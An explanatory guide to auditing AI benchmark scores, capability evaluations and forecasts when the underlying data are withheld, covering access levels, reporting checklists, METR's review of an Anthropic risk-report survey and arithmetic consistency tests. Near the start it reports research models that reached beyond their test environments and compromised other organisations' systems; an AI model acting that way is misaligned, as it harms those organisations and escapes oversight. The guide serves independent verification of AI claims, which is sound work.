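# Auditing forecasts and evaluations when the underlying data are undisclosed or unavailable

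## What outside reviewers face when the data are missing

Numerical claims about artificial intelligence (AI) are either measurements of what AI systems can do now or predictions of what will happen later. A capability evaluation is a test, or a set of tests, that measures how well an AI system performs some kind of task, such as finding security flaws in software. A benchmark is a capability evaluation with fixed tasks and a fixed scoring method, so that people can compare systems. A quantitative forecast is a numerical prediction, in the form of a date, an amount or a probability, derived from past and present data.

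Forecasts and evaluations rest on underlying data, the records used to compute the published figure, such as task-by-task results, survey answers or company accounts. Often the public sees the figure but never the records. An outside reviewer, someone who checks a claim using only material that anyone can obtain, then has to decide how far to believe a number they cannot recompute.

In *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*, 2026), the computer security researcher Thorsten Holz argued that the most important findings about the most advanced AI are also the hardest to verify. Holz pointed to disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credited the companies with reporting this, but held that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened. The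 claim about discovery is slightly too strong. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, detected and contained an intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. However, Hugging Face could see only its own side of the incident, and OpenAI held the records of the test.

Mathematical results can be easier to check than most claims about AI, a contrast Tech Policy Press also draws. An unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and the solutions included machine-checkable proofs that anyone can download and verify in minutes. Reviewers don't need access to the model because the proofs contain all the evidence required. Most claims about AI don't include all their evidence. A benchmark score, for example, only summarizes evidence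 that reviewers would have to obtain separately.

### From the records to the published claim

In one invented example, a developer announces that its new model solved 72.4% of a benchmark of 250 software repair tasks but publishes no task-level results. In another, an analyst forecasts that an AI company's yearly revenue will grow from $10 billion to more than $40 billion within three years. The forecast uses a growth rate that the company gave the analyst but has never published.

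Each claim is the result of four steps in which somebody records data, processes them, condenses them into a summary statistic, and then says in words what the statistic means.

| Link in the chain | Benchmark score | Revenue forecast | What an outsider can usually see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying data | The model's answer to each task, with the test conditions | The company's sales records | Nothing, unless the holder releases them |
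| Processing | Marking the answers, dropping faulty tasks, deciding how many attempts count | Deciding which sales count and over which months to measure growth | A description, sometimes code |
| Summary statistic | 181 of 250 tasks, or 72.4% | A yearly growth rate | The benchmark percentage, but not the growth rate |
| Published claim | "The model can repair most software faults" | "Revenue will pass $40 billion within three years" | All of it |

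The item-level data behind a benchmark score nearly always exist at some point. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that every benchmark run generates the test conditions, the content of each item, the model's response and a score for each response, and that evaluators routinely discard this evidence once they have the total. The same paper describes OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million such responses from 444 models, so keeping and sharing these records is feasible. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a proposed common format for evaluation results, stores the summary scores for a run in one record and the outcome for each sample in a companion record.

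Summaries omit much of the information in the underlying records. The item-level paper compares 66 models from before November 2023 on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, with 72 models from after June 2024 on MMLU-Pro, a version designed to be harder. The newer models still scored markedly higher. Nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the models had improved, the test had become too easy to separate them, or its questions had leaked into their training data.

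Processing is hard to check because a written description can leave out the choices that mattered. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a reporting guide published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a government department, on behalf of an international network of evaluation bodies, asks evaluators to state how they scored the answers. If they used a second AI model to score them, they should give its version and instructions and say how far humans checked its work. They should also state the version and settings of the model being tested.

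Without the underlying data, outside reviewers can fully examine only the step from statistic to claim. For example, they can question whether success on 181 repair tasks supports a statement about "most software faults", which depends on what the tasks were like. However, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that public information rarely shows whether a developer's conclusions generalise, or whether someone softened or withheld negative findings.

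### Five ways for data to be out of reach

Sometimes the data no longer exist or were never recorded. A test team may have logged only the final score, or deleted the transcripts to save storage. Neither cooperation nor legal pressure can recover these records, so the only remedy, if there is one, is to run the test again.

In other cases the data exist, but the holder releases none of them. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who develop AI safety benchmarks, found that participants from industry relied heavily on internal evaluations. Companies often update these evaluations using logs of user activity and findings from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but they rarely document or share the practice. Outsiders may not know that an evaluation took place, so they cannot tell whether a published result is the only one or the best of several.

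Redaction, the removal of specific content from a document before publication, leaves reviewers with more information than withholding everything. If the publisher marks the cuts, a reader can see roughly how much is missing and which argument it was part of. Unmarked cuts are much worse because the document looks complete.

An author may also cite data that readers cannot open, such as a commercial database, an internal memo or a private conversation. Reviewers can ask whether the author ever held the data. Authors copy figures from one another, so a number with five citations may come from a single unseen source. In the forecast example, the analyst has the growth rate but may never have seen the sales records behind it.

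Finally, the holder may show the data only to a privileged reviewer, a third party who sees them under an agreement and reports to people who have not seen them. The nonprofit evaluator METR plays this role when it reviews developers' risk reports. The public then relies on the reviewer's competence and independence, and on the terms of the agreement. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant such access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the work's timing, scope and publication.

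One claim can involve several of these at once. Outside reviewers can't tell lost data from withheld data until the holder says which they are, so it makes sense to ask early.

### Why holders keep data back

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies may withhold details about training data to protect intellectual property, keep a competitive advantage or improve security, but that non-disclosure can also conceal problems such as the use of unlicensed material. A reviewer therefore has to check whether the stated reason fits the specific information withheld.

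Trade secrecy covers information that is valuable because competitors lack it, such as training methods or the growth rate in the forecast example. It is a weaker reason for withholding the number of attempts the model had at each benchmark task, because a competitor could hardly exploit that information.

An evaluation that draws on user logs may contain private conversations, which the holder should not publish. Totals over many users are usually safe to publish, although totals for very small groups can identify someone.

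Security is the strongest ground for withholding an entire dataset. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon may contain detailed questions and correct answers about building weapons, and a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would show others how to do it. For hazardous datasets, ISED recommends publishing how the evaluators built and validated the dataset, with descriptive information and perhaps synthetic examples, and sharing the contents only with vetted recipients who need them. It distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need the full details to fix the system.

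The last common reason for withholding data is contamination. Once test questions are public, they may end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well because they have already seen the answers. ISED proposes keeping part of each benchmark private as a control. How large that part should be is an open question, but it probably needs to be large, because developers can generate new training material that resembles the public questions. However, contamination is a reason to withhold only the questions and answers. A list of 250 passes and failures against anonymous task numbers reveals none of the questions, so fear of contamination would not justify withholding it in the benchmark example.

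*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that developers and evaluators each need confidentiality from the other, and that current arrangements serve evaluators especially badly. A developer that knows the test in advance can prepare its model for it.

### Reproduction, replication, verification and audit

People use the words "reproducibility" and "replicability" loosely, but missing data affect each differently. The US National Academies' *New Report Examines Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent computational results from the same input data, steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as getting consistent results across studies that ask the same scientific question, each with its own data.

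To reproduce the benchmark score, a reviewer would mark the model's 250 stored answers by the developer's method and check whether 181 pass. This is impossible without the answers. Running the model on the tasks again is a borderline case, but it is better counted as replication because it produces new answers, and models commonly respond with some randomness. Replication doesn't require the original records, but a mismatch is hard to interpret. If a second team gets 64%, the developer may have overstated the result, or the second team may have used a different version of the model, different tools or less time per task.

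Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Any method of confirming it will do, so a reviewer might verify a revenue figure from a tax filing without reproducing anything.

The same paper defines an audit more broadly, as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. Its proposal for auditing leading AI developers requires deep access to non-public information. Outside reviewers without that access cannot carry out a full audit, but they can still apply much of an auditor's method to public material.

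### What different kinds of access allow

Which of these checks a reviewer can run depends on their access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual terms for levels of access. With black-box access, a reviewer can send inputs to a system and observe its outputs. With white-box access, the reviewer can examine the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activity, and can train it further. Grey-box access lies between the two and might include the probabilities the model assigned to possible outputs. The paper also describes outside-the-box access to documents and data about development and deployment, including methods, source code, training data and findings from internal evaluations.

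In the paper's comparison, white-box access gives a reviewer the entire model but not the developer's methods or data. In the benchmark example, a reviewer could study a complete copy of the model for months and still not know which 181 tasks it passed on the day of the test, or whether the developer had quietly removed any others, because those facts are in the documents.

Reviewers also need enough time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model, information about it and time to work. Its lowest level, AL1, combines black-box access with minimal information; AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information. In practice, evaluators tend to work near the lowest level. Two respected testing groups, Apollo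 Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) found that testers often share a single usage-capped connection to a model and reach the cap before they can run a large evaluation.

Anyone can test a released product, but such tests are a poor substitute for the missing data. Charnock and colleagues point out that safeguards on the public version can hide the model's capabilities, and that usage limits may keep reviewers from collecting enough results for a statistically meaningful answer. The developer may also have run its evaluation on a version it never released.

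### What a reviewer would want to know

An outsider can start by estimating how much chance could have affected the benchmark score, which requires only the score and the number of tasks. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for the luck of which questions were on the test, runs from 74% to 89%. The same calculation for 181 of 250 gives about 67% to 78%, if the tasks resemble a random sample of similar ones and the model had one attempt at each.

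The reviewer would next ask whether those conditions hold, how the developer marked the answers, which tools the model could use, and whether the benchmark always had 250 tasks. If it began with 280 and the developer dropped 30 as faulty after the model failed them, the score on the original set would be 181 out of 280, or 65%, which is below the bottom of the interval. The interval would not account for this because confidence intervals cover only chance variation and not choices made in processing.

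The forecast depends heavily on the undisclosed growth rate. At 60% growth a year, $10 billion becomes about $41 billion after three years and the forecast comes true, but at 50% it becomes about $34 billion and the forecast fails. The reviewer would therefore ask what period the growth rate covers, since a single good quarter of 12.5% growth, compounded over four quarters, also comes to about 60% a year. The reviewer would also ask which sales the company counted, and whether the analyst saw the accounts or was only given a figure.

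Complete task-level results would show whether the model solved 181 tasks, but even complete sales records would show only how fast the company has grown so far, not whether it can keep growing at that rate for three more years.

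## Listing the claims and the data each one rests on

A report on an AI system may contain dozens of numbers, but its conclusion depends on only a few of them. Reviewers who check the numbers in the order they appear can spend days on ones that don't affect the conclusion. They work faster if they first write down what the report concludes, what that conclusion depends on, and how much of that evidence outsiders can see.

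### Building the table

The auditor first splits the conclusion into claims that could be true or false separately. "The model can repair most software faults", from the invented benchmark announcement, contains at least three: that the model solved 181 of 250 tasks, that it did so under conditions similar to ordinary use, and that the tasks resemble software faults in general.

The next step is to list every input each claim depends on, whether a number, a dataset or an assumption. Working from the claim rather than the report's text matters because a list copied from the text will leave out whatever the author left out. For example, a model's score depends on how many attempts it had at each task, even if that number isn't in the announcement.

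The auditor should then trace each citation back to its original source. A risk report may cite a system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model and its tests), which cites a survey that nobody outside the company has read. The intermediate documents are worth reading even when the original source is unavailable, because they sometimes contain details that the later summary left out.

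The last step is to mark each input as public, derivable (anyone can calculate it from public figures), cited without access, redacted, or absent (the claim depends on it but the report never mentions it). The table below shows these labels for the two invented examples, supposing that the benchmark announcement has an appendix with a blacked-out passage about the model's tools.

| Claim | Input | Status |
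|---|---|---|
| The model can repair most software faults | Score of 72.4% on 250 tasks | Public |
| | Number of tasks solved | Derivable: 181 |
| | Tools the model could use | Redacted |
| | Attempts allowed at each task | Absent |
| | How the benchmark's makers chose the tasks | Absent |
| Revenue will pass $40 billion within three years | Current revenue of $10 billion | Public |
| | Growth rate the forecast needs | Derivable: about 59% a year |
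| | Growth rate the company gave the analyst | Cited without access |
| | Which sales the company counted | Absent |

Absent inputs are the easiest to miss, since nothing on the page draws attention to them.

### Ranking the gaps

Few reviewers have time to pursue every gap, so the next step is to rank the gaps by materiality, meaning whether a missing or wrong input could change the conclusion readers will act on. For each unseen input, the reviewer asks what values it could reasonably have and whether the conclusion holds for all of them.

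"Most software faults" here means more than half. If the developer quietly dropped tasks that the model had failed, the score on the original set would be as low as 50% only if it had dropped 112 of them. That seems unlikely, so dropped tasks rank low. The number of attempts ranks much higher. If the model had ten attempts at each task and one success was enough, it may have succeeded in as few as 181 of 2,500 attempts, or about 7%. The choice of tasks also ranks high, because a benchmark made up of easy faults would undermine the claim even if every result were correct.

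The ranking depends on the claim. If the developer had instead announced that its model beat a rival that scored 70%, nine dropped failures would be enough to reverse the result, since 181 out of 259 is 69.9%. The benchmark's history would then be one of the first things to ask about. For a forecast, the reviewer can often express the test as a break-even value, the value of the unseen input at which the conclusion would change.

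### Two checklists for evaluation reports

Reviewers can use an existing reporting standard to help identify the inputs. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed one for benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies in developing it, and expect it to be fairly easy to extend to other subjects, such as cybersecurity.

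Under STREAM, a report should explain which threat a test is relevant to, give a sample question and answer, and state what result would "rule in" or "rule out" the dangerous capability. It should give the number of test questions and describe how the evaluators marked the answers and checked the marking. It should also identify the exact version of the model and the active safeguards, and describe the elicitation, which means getting the model to show what it can do, for example by giving it suitable tools and instructions. Results should come with a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and a comparison with human performance or a reason for omitting one. The last items cover interpretation, including what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong, how long the developer had to study the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed about them.

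A reviewer applies the standard to one evaluation at a time, checking whether the report answers each question. The paper also provides a scoring rubric. When an answer would be dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show the details to an independent third party and include a statement from that party in the report.

McCaslin and colleagues reviewed existing practice and concluded that model reports frequently omit basic details of method and often present privately developed tests with little documentation. Some reports used altered versions of published benchmarks without clearly explaining the changes. For example, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into open-ended questions for its o3 model. This probably improved the test, but outsiders can't compare the new scores with the old ones unless they know exactly what changed.

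*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the circumstances of an evaluation. An audit card describes who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. Throughout, the evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The card has nine components, and a reviewer scores each one 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information or 2 for a comprehensive account.

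Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to 2025 and found an average of 0.86. Reports did fairly well on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25). They did badly on access and resources (0.35) and worst on integrity (0.15), which covers how the evaluators were selected and paid. The report on DeepSeek's R1 model earned one point for scope, one for method and nothing else, for a score of 2/9, or 0.22. Four documents from Google DeepMind ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so knowing the developer is a poor guide to how much a report will disclose.

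Both checklists measure disclosure, not the quality of the work. Staufer and colleagues would give full marks to evaluators who stated that nobody had reviewed their work and justified that decision. The audit card average weights all nine components equally, regardless of their importance to the conclusion. A reviewer will usually learn more from the individual zeros than from the overall score, and can add those zeros to the table of inputs.

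### Do the results support the claims?

A developer can disclose a great deal and still fail to connect its results with its conclusion. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argued that most reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had this problem. OpenAI, for example, treated its o3 model as just short of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Yet o3 did well on one of the four tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three, and OpenAI didn't explain why those scores indicated safety or what scores would have led it to a different conclusion. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests, with no human comparison. Both reports lacked a threshold, and without one no score can count for or against the claim.

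Stein-Perlman also argued that weak elicitation made models look less capable than they were. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in Anthropic's test, although it had scored 0.51 in an earlier test by METR. Google DeepMind's score on an AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

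Stein-Perlman says these examples are cherry-picked, because too little is public for a systematic analysis. They show that a reported score can be far too low, but not how often this happens. The complaint about missing explanations is stronger, since any reader can check whether a report gives the threshold.

Anthropic had noted that its RE-Bench scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and Stein-Perlman replied that it should explain why. No comment below the post is identified as a company's reply. One commenter defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that the tests of the time didn't require long-term memory or continuous learning, so a model could do well on them and still be of limited use in practice. This may well be right, but a developer that relies on the argument should include it in the report.

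### A safety conclusion based on a staff survey

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) included a section on the danger that AI systems could automate research and development (R&D), speeding up science and technology so much that they upset the balance of power or escape human control. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, posed a very low risk of such a catastrophe because the model could not yet fully automate the work of researchers.

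METR examined that section in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which it published in May 2026. Anthropic gave METR non-public material, including the questions of an internal survey and details of how it had followed up the answers. Other readers had only a short table of evidence. The main inputs look like this:

| Input | What readers could see | Status | Effect on the conclusion |
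|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from 16 technical staff | A summary | Cited without access | Main support |
| Wording of the survey | A paraphrase | Cited without access | Decides what the answers mean |
| Results on hard software problems | 21.24 of 45 solved on average | Public; 47% is derivable | Small: no threshold in the table |
| Second internal suite of research tasks | 0.613, against a threshold of 0.6 | Score public, tasks cited without access | None: the score was too high to rule the capability out |
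| Charts of progress between models | "Relatively steady", with low confidence | Cited without access | Small |
| Reason to treat AI research as an early warning for other fields | A bare statement | Absent | Large |
| Reason to think partial automation is safe | Nothing | Absent | Large |

The model had also reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in another internal suite. Because the automated tests could no longer show that the model was too weak, the conclusion depended mostly on the survey. Anthropic had asked the 16 staff whether they thought it more than 50% likely that, within three months, better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model) would make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. It reported that none of them thought so.

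METR considered the wording a significant problem. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 49%. That range is wide for a claim of very low risk. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write any percentage.

METR rated the sample size as only a minor issue. Anthropic had picked the 16 people from particular channels and roles, but even if they had been a random sample and had all agreed, as many as 17% of the wider staff could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. A larger sample would not have fixed the problem with the wording, because even if 1,600 people had chosen the same answer, each person's estimate could still have been anywhere between 0% and 50%. METR also doubted that employees can judge such things accurately, based on its randomised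 trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity, and rated this issue as significant.

METR objected that the survey's framing could have nudged employees towards low answers. The title mentioned ASL-4, the safety level above the one Anthropic applied to Opus 4.6, and Anthropic told staff in the opening line that their answers would help rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic had also followed up individually with the people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in those exchanges, although it received only summaries of them, and it classed both the framing and the follow-ups as minor issues.

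According to METR, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 discloses that five of the 16 respondents did not choose the lowest option at first. Anthropic explained that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Any careful reader could have found this by following the citation, but only METR could learn that one of the five never directly answered the question afterwards. The accurate count was therefore 11 low answers at first and 15 after the follow-up, with one person unaccounted for.

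METR published two versions of its review, an original and an update that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The update dropped two objections to how Anthropic had described the survey. One, which METR had rated significant, was about the miscount. The other, a minor one, was that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the scaffolding improvements the survey asked about. METR kept its objections to the sample size, the wording and the framing, which Anthropic could fix only by running a new survey.

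METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in the original report. It rated none of the issues critical, meaning likely to affect the key conclusion, but said it would probably have rated some of them critical if it had had neither outside evidence nor the additional evidence Anthropic supplied. Materiality therefore depends on what else is known, and reviewers should revisit their ranking as new evidence arrives.

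Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but METR published it with nothing removed. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was justified in keeping the survey out of its report.

### When the test criteria are secret

In the Anthropic case, readers could see the threshold of 0.6 and that the model had passed it. Readers can't make the same check for the US government's voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026 in *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register. According to *New AI Executive Order*, a guide for developers by the law firm Jenner & Block, the government will develop a classified benchmark to determine which models the framework covers.

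On 4 August, the White House reviewed a draft of its AI model evaluation framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Forlini reported that the White House had no plans to publish the document (*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). A first release of 132 pages followed within two weeks, but Marcus found that redactions covered nearly everything of interest (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

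Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the "trusted partners" who may use models before release, the legal authority for the arrangement, and the terms on which AI companies join a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records it had found, even though, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, an agreement had been reached in September.

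The refusal came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the records run to 60 pages: the seven-page framework, dated 31 July; a seven-page draft executive order, which the government offered as the record on legal authority; and 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, totalling 46 pages. The government cited national security, a cybersecurity law, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of presidential and legal advice. A reviewer's table should list the framework as withheld, because the government has confirmed that it holds it, and GOLD EAGLE's terms as absent, because the index contains no record described that way. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds by 6 November.

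Suppose a company announces that its model has been through this review. An outsider with the model's answer to every test question still couldn't judge whether it did well enough without knowing the standard. The outsider may also not know whether the framework covers the model. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists coverage among the things still unknown in mid-October.

In The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works. The index gives this some support, since a seven-page document is unlikely to contain a detailed set of test questions. The government could probably publish who runs the tests, which kinds of models they cover and what happens when a model fails, without revealing the questions.

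## Checking whether the published numbers can all be true

A table of inputs usually includes several public numbers, which a reviewer can check against each other without the data holder's help, sometimes with only a calculator. A consistency test checks whether a single dataset could have produced all the published numbers. If none could, at least one number is wrong or doesn't mean what the reader thought it meant.

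### Percentages that cannot occur

The number of questions a model answers correctly is a whole number, so only certain percentages are possible. Suppose a developer reports a score of 71.3% from one run on a benchmark of 198 questions. The model would score 71.2% with 141 correct answers and 71.7% with 142, so no number of correct answers gives 71.3%.

Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced this check in *The GRIM Test* (2017) for the average ratings that psychologists publish. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". The reviewer starts with the rounding interval, the range of exact values that would round to the published one. For a score of 71.3%, it runs from 71.25% up to, but not including, 71.35%. Multiplying both ends by 198, the number of items, gives 141.08 and 141.27. No whole number lies between them, so the score is impossible as described.

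The score may still be genuine if the description is incomplete. Averaging four runs could produce it (565 correct out of 792), and so could averaging five (706 out of 990). Averaging two or three could not, because no number of correct answers out of 396 or 594 gives 71.3%. A single run could also produce the score if the developer had dropped three questions, since 139 out of 195 is 71.3%. The reviewer can therefore ask the developer how many runs it averaged and how many questions it counted.

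Every possible score on 250 tasks is a multiple of 0.4%, so the 72.4% in the invented benchmark announcement passes the test. A score of 72.3% or 72.5% would have failed.

The GRIM test becomes weaker as the number of questions grows. At one decimal place there are 1,001 percentages from 0.0 to 100.0. One run on 198 questions can produce only 199 of them, about a fifth, so a random one would usually fail the test. With 500 questions about half the values are possible, and with 1,000 all of them are, so no score can fail. Pooling several runs has the same effect. Five runs on 198 questions can produce 991 of the 1,001 values, so pooling could explain a score of 71.3%, but also almost any other score. More decimal places restore some of the test's power, so it helps to look for a more precise version of the score in an appendix or data file.

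Brown and Heathers tried the test on 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals. Only 71 gave enough information. Of those, 36 contained at least one mean that appeared to be impossible, and 16 contained several. *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025) reports that Brown and Heathers contacted the researchers behind nine papers, which led to corrections.

### False alarms from GRIM

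GRIM works only if the reviewer knows what was counted, how many were counted, and how the results were rounded. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) gives several examples of reviewers getting these wrong.

Sakaluk applied GRIM-style checks to the average attractiveness ratings in Wisman and Shrira's experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal, and found several that looked impossible. He had assumed that each participant gave one whole-number rating. Wisman and Shrira replied that each participant's score combined two or three ratings, such as pleasantness and sexiness. The check should therefore have multiplied each average by two or three times the number of participants, and some of the "impossible" averages were in fact possible. The same mistake is easy to make with an AI benchmark that gives partial credit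 or averages the marks of several graders.

A missing final zero can also change the result of this check. If 16 people give whole-number ratings that average 3.4, the ratings must add up to between 53.6 and 55.2, so the total could be 54 or 55. If the 3.4 stands for 3.40, however, the total must lie between 54.32 and 54.48, a range that contains no whole number. Software often drops a final zero, so the reviewer should look at how many decimal places the other numbers in the same table have.

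Values exactly halfway between two rounded numbers also need care. A model that solves 57 of 80 tasks scores 71.25%, which most people round to 71.3%, but some software rounds halves to the nearest even digit and gives 71.2%. *Statistical heartburn*, a re-examination of four papers from the Cornell Food and Brand Lab, accepted either rounding to avoid false alarms. According to Crone and Green, it still found at least 150 inconsistencies and impossible values.

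Rounding intervals are also useful for quantities that aren't counts, such as company revenue. Suppose an analyst starts from $10 billion, assumes growth of 60% a year, and arrives at $43 billion after three years. Those inputs give about $41 billion if they are exact, but they may be rounded. $10 billion could stand for anything from $9.5 billion to $10.5 billion, and 60% for anything from 59.5% to 60.5%. The result could then be anywhere from about $38.5 billion to $43.4 billion, so $43 billion is possible but $45 billion would not be.

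### Checking the error bar

A related test, GRIMMER, checks whether a published standard deviation (a measure of how widely the results are spread) is possible given the mean and the sample size. When every task is a pass or a fail, the check is simpler because the score itself determines the spread. The standard error, which measures how much a score is likely to vary by chance, is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

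where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. For 181 out of 250 this gives 2.8 percentage points, and the margin for a 95% confidence interval is about twice that, or 5.5 points. A developer who reports 72.4% ± 2.8 or ± 5.5 has probably used the ordinary formula.

If the developer reports ± 1.3 instead, its description is incomplete. The developer may have run the model five times and treated the results as 1,250 separate answers, for which the formula gives 1.3. That would make the score look more certain than it is, because a model that fails a hard task once will probably fail it again, and repeated attempts don't show how the model would do on different tasks. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) illustrates the size of this error with an invented dataset of 700 measurements from 10 people, with an overall accuracy of 85.7%.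 Treating the measurements as independent gives an interval of 82.9% to 88.1%. Accounting for the repeated measurements from each person widens it to 67.7% to 91.6%.

### Scores that constrain each other

Many AI safety tools are classifiers, which sort cases into groups. Suppose a developer tests a filter on 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and the filter has to block the harmful ones. A confusion matrix counts the four possible outcomes:

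| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 80 true positives | 90 false positives |
| Allowed | 20 false negatives | 810 true negatives |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of harmless requests that it allows, here 810 out of 900, or 0.90. Accuracy is the share of all requests that it handles correctly, here 890 out of 1,000, or 0.89.

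Developers often publish these three scores without the matrix. The scores are connected, because accuracy is an average of the other two, weighted by the share of positive (here, harmful) cases:

accuracy = share × sensitivity + (1 − share) × specificity

Rearranging this gives the share of positive cases that the published scores imply:

share = (accuracy − specificity) / (sensitivity − specificity)

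Suppose a developer reports a sensitivity of 0.80, a specificity of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.87, and states that 10% of the requests were harmful. The three scores imply that the share of harmful requests was (0.87 − 0.90) / (0.80 − 0.90), or 30%, which contradicts the stated 10%. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even if each score were off by up to 0.005, the share would be between 20% and 40%.

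This check works well only if sensitivity and specificity are far apart. Baygin and colleagues give the example of a sensitivity of 0.91 with a specificity and an accuracy of 0.90. After rounding, these scores fit any share of positive cases from 0% to 100%. A cruder check needs no information about the mix of cases. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so it must lie between them. An accuracy of 0.95 is impossible if the other two are 0.90 and 0.92.

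Some reports give precision, the share of blocked requests that really were harmful, in place of specificity. Bowes, Hall and Gray (2012), in *Comparing the performance of fault prediction models which report multiple performance measures*, provide a formula for this case:

share = p(1 − a) / (p − 2pr + r)

where p is precision, a is accuracy and r is sensitivity, which is also called recall. For the matrix above, with a precision of 0.47, the formula correctly gives 10%.

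Bowes and colleagues wanted to compare 601 models for predicting software faults, described in 42 studies that used different measures, so they converted the published scores back into confusion matrices. Although finding errors was not their main aim, they found a few studies in which the share of faulty components implied by the results differed from the stated share. They later published the method as *DConfusion*, and other researchers have used it to look for inconsistencies.

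### Trying every possible count

If the numbers of positive and negative cases are known, a computer can run a stricter test by trying every possible confusion matrix. With 100 harmful and 900 harmless requests, the filter could have blocked anywhere from 0 to 100 harmful requests and allowed anywhere from 0 to 900 harmless ones, which makes 91,001 combinations. A sensitivity of 0.80 means that it blocked exactly 80 harmful requests, because 79 or 81 would give a different score. A specificity of 0.90 means that it allowed between 806 and 814 harmless ones. It therefore handled between 886 and 894 requests correctly. All nine remaining combinations give an accuracy of 0.89, so if the developer had reported 0.87, the three scores could not all be true. If the developer had published the scores as 0.8000, 0.9000 and 0.8900, only one combination would remain.

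The free software package mlscorecheck automates this test. The user enters the published scores, their precision and a description of the experiment (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023, *mlscorecheck*). For each possible number of true positives, the package works out which numbers of true negatives would give each published score, then checks whether any whole number fits all the scores. This avoids trying every combination. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, say that this makes the test practical for millions of cases, and that the test supports 20 common scores.

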